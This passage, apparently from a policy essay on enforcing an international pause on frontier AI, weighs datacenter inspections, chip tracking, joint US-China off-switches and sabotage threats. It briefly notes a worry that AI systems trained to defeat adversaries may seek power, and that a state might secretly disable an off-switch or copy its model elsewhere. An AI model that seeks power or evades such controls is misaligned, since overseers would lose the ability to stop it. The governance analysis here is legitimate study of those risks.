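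Even a few random checks can work well. If 1 percent of the records hid forbidden work, checking 300 would expose some of it about 95 percent of the time. But this applies only to datacenters that the inspectors know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of the same design, does not cover chip tracking, and it acknowledges that the scheme would fail if a government could help a company build a datacenter in secret.

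*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. It also finds that they could verify rules on datacenters within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would require installing special-purpose hardware and jointly building a datacenter that both sides trust to analyse secret data.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors who check one may learn a great deal about the other. Vaynman and Volpe would prefer that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for instance by giving them distinct hardware. This would not help a leading state that wants all frontier development to stop. If a limit covered every large training run, inspectors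 would not need to distinguish military from civilian AI, but they would still be working in buildings full of military and commercial secrets.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Where large datacenters are | In use |
| Visits to count chips | How many chips a known site has | Possible now, if states agree |
| Location checks on the chip | Whether chips have moved | At an early stage in late 2025 |
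| Network taps with random checks | What the chips are doing | Draft design |
| Jointly trusted datacenter | Whether secret data show a breach | Design, a few years from use |

Better detection alone would not make a weak threat sufficient. If inspections raised the leader's chance of detecting a crossing from 0.7 to 0.95, and nothing else changed, its chance of stopping the rival would rise from about 0.25 to 0.34, less than half of the 0.73 it needs. Inspections may help more by convincing the rival that the leader's pause is real, which makes waiting more attractive.

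### Joint off-switches

An off-switch could stop AI chips without an attack. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that, under the plan's off-switch, American chips run only while China keeps sending them encrypted messages to continue, and Chinese chips need messages from the United States. The United States also puts nearly all its datacenters in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada.

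Nobody has built such a system, and moving the datacenters would take far too long to help with an urgent pause. The plan would overcome Mazarr's objection that neither country could hit enough targets in the other's homeland. But Forethought doubts that a government would use its power to shut down the other's datacenters. If the United States broke the deal and China retaliated, both countries would lose their datacenters, whereas both would keep them if China chose to race instead. The United States might also have secretly disabled the off-switch or copied its best model elsewhere.

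Under the plan, both countries keep adding chips while they hold back software, which makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Forethought calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence recursion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, a recursion that would once have taken a year might take two weeks. Forethought therefore leans towards freezing the supply of chips first and letting software improve slowly. A leader that negotiates a long pause has good reason to ask for a chip freeze too, even if it plans to use the time for research.

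### Whether threats lead to inspections or secrecy

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that threats of sabotage can develop into verification that states agree to. Mazarr doubts this. He approvingly quotes ChatGPT's summary of his strategy, according to which threats of disruption may encourage secrecy and arms races.

Cold War history partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja. According to Fujimoto and Benz, both superpowers kept looking for an advantage until deterrence became unstable, and that instability led them to negotiate arms control treaties. But a country could reveal how many missile submarines it had without revealing where they were, whereas inspectors of AI datacenters would learn where the chips are, which is what an attacker needs to know. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a rival a reason to refuse the leader access to its datacenters. This adds to MIRI's circularity objection,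 which was that the leader needs access before it can make a useful threat.

Iraq hid and dispersed its nuclear work after the Osirak raid, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites. Both were responding to real attacks, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how a state would respond to a threat that nobody carries out. India and Pakistan are a more hopeful example, since each feared an attack before they reached their agreement, but the agreement did not limit either country's weapons programme.

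A leader could try to reward openness by promising never to attack a datacenter that the rival has opened to inspectors, and threatening only hidden ones. The rival could then protect its chips by declaring them. If inspectors found forbidden work at a declared site, the leader would have to respond in another way, such as restricting trade or ending its pause. But the promise would be hard to believe, because Iran had declared its new enrichment plant only a day before the bombing began.

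The leader may not have long to make this transition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that AI projects could become very resistant to hackers and covert sabotage, which would leave missiles as the only threat. They also worry that states in a long standoff would train AI systems to defeat an adversary, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. The standoff could then worsen the problem the leader had paused to solve.

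| Option | Does it hold the rival back? | How soon could it work? | What must the leader reveal? | How might it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage threat | Only at the threshold, and only if the rival believes it | Months, if the leader has the means | The threshold and some of its capabilities | The rival calls the bluff, or a false alarm leads to war |
| No-attack promises and resilience | No | Months for promises, years for resilience | Some of its plans and policies | The rival overtakes the leader, or trust collapses |
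| AGI Rideout | No | Work can start now but takes years | Very little | A danger appears that the leader cannot counter |
| Agreed halt | Yes, probably below the safety gate | Probably years | Where its chips are and what they do | Someone builds in secret or leaves the agreement |
| Trade threat | Perhaps, by bringing the rival into a deal | Months | Very little | The rival accepts the losses |
| Public agreement to punish defection | Slightly | As soon as it has wide support | Nothing | The rival expects its AI to obey it anyway |
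| Joint off-switch | Yes, while it works | Years | Where its chips are, plus a means of stopping them | The rival disables it, or the leader will not use it |
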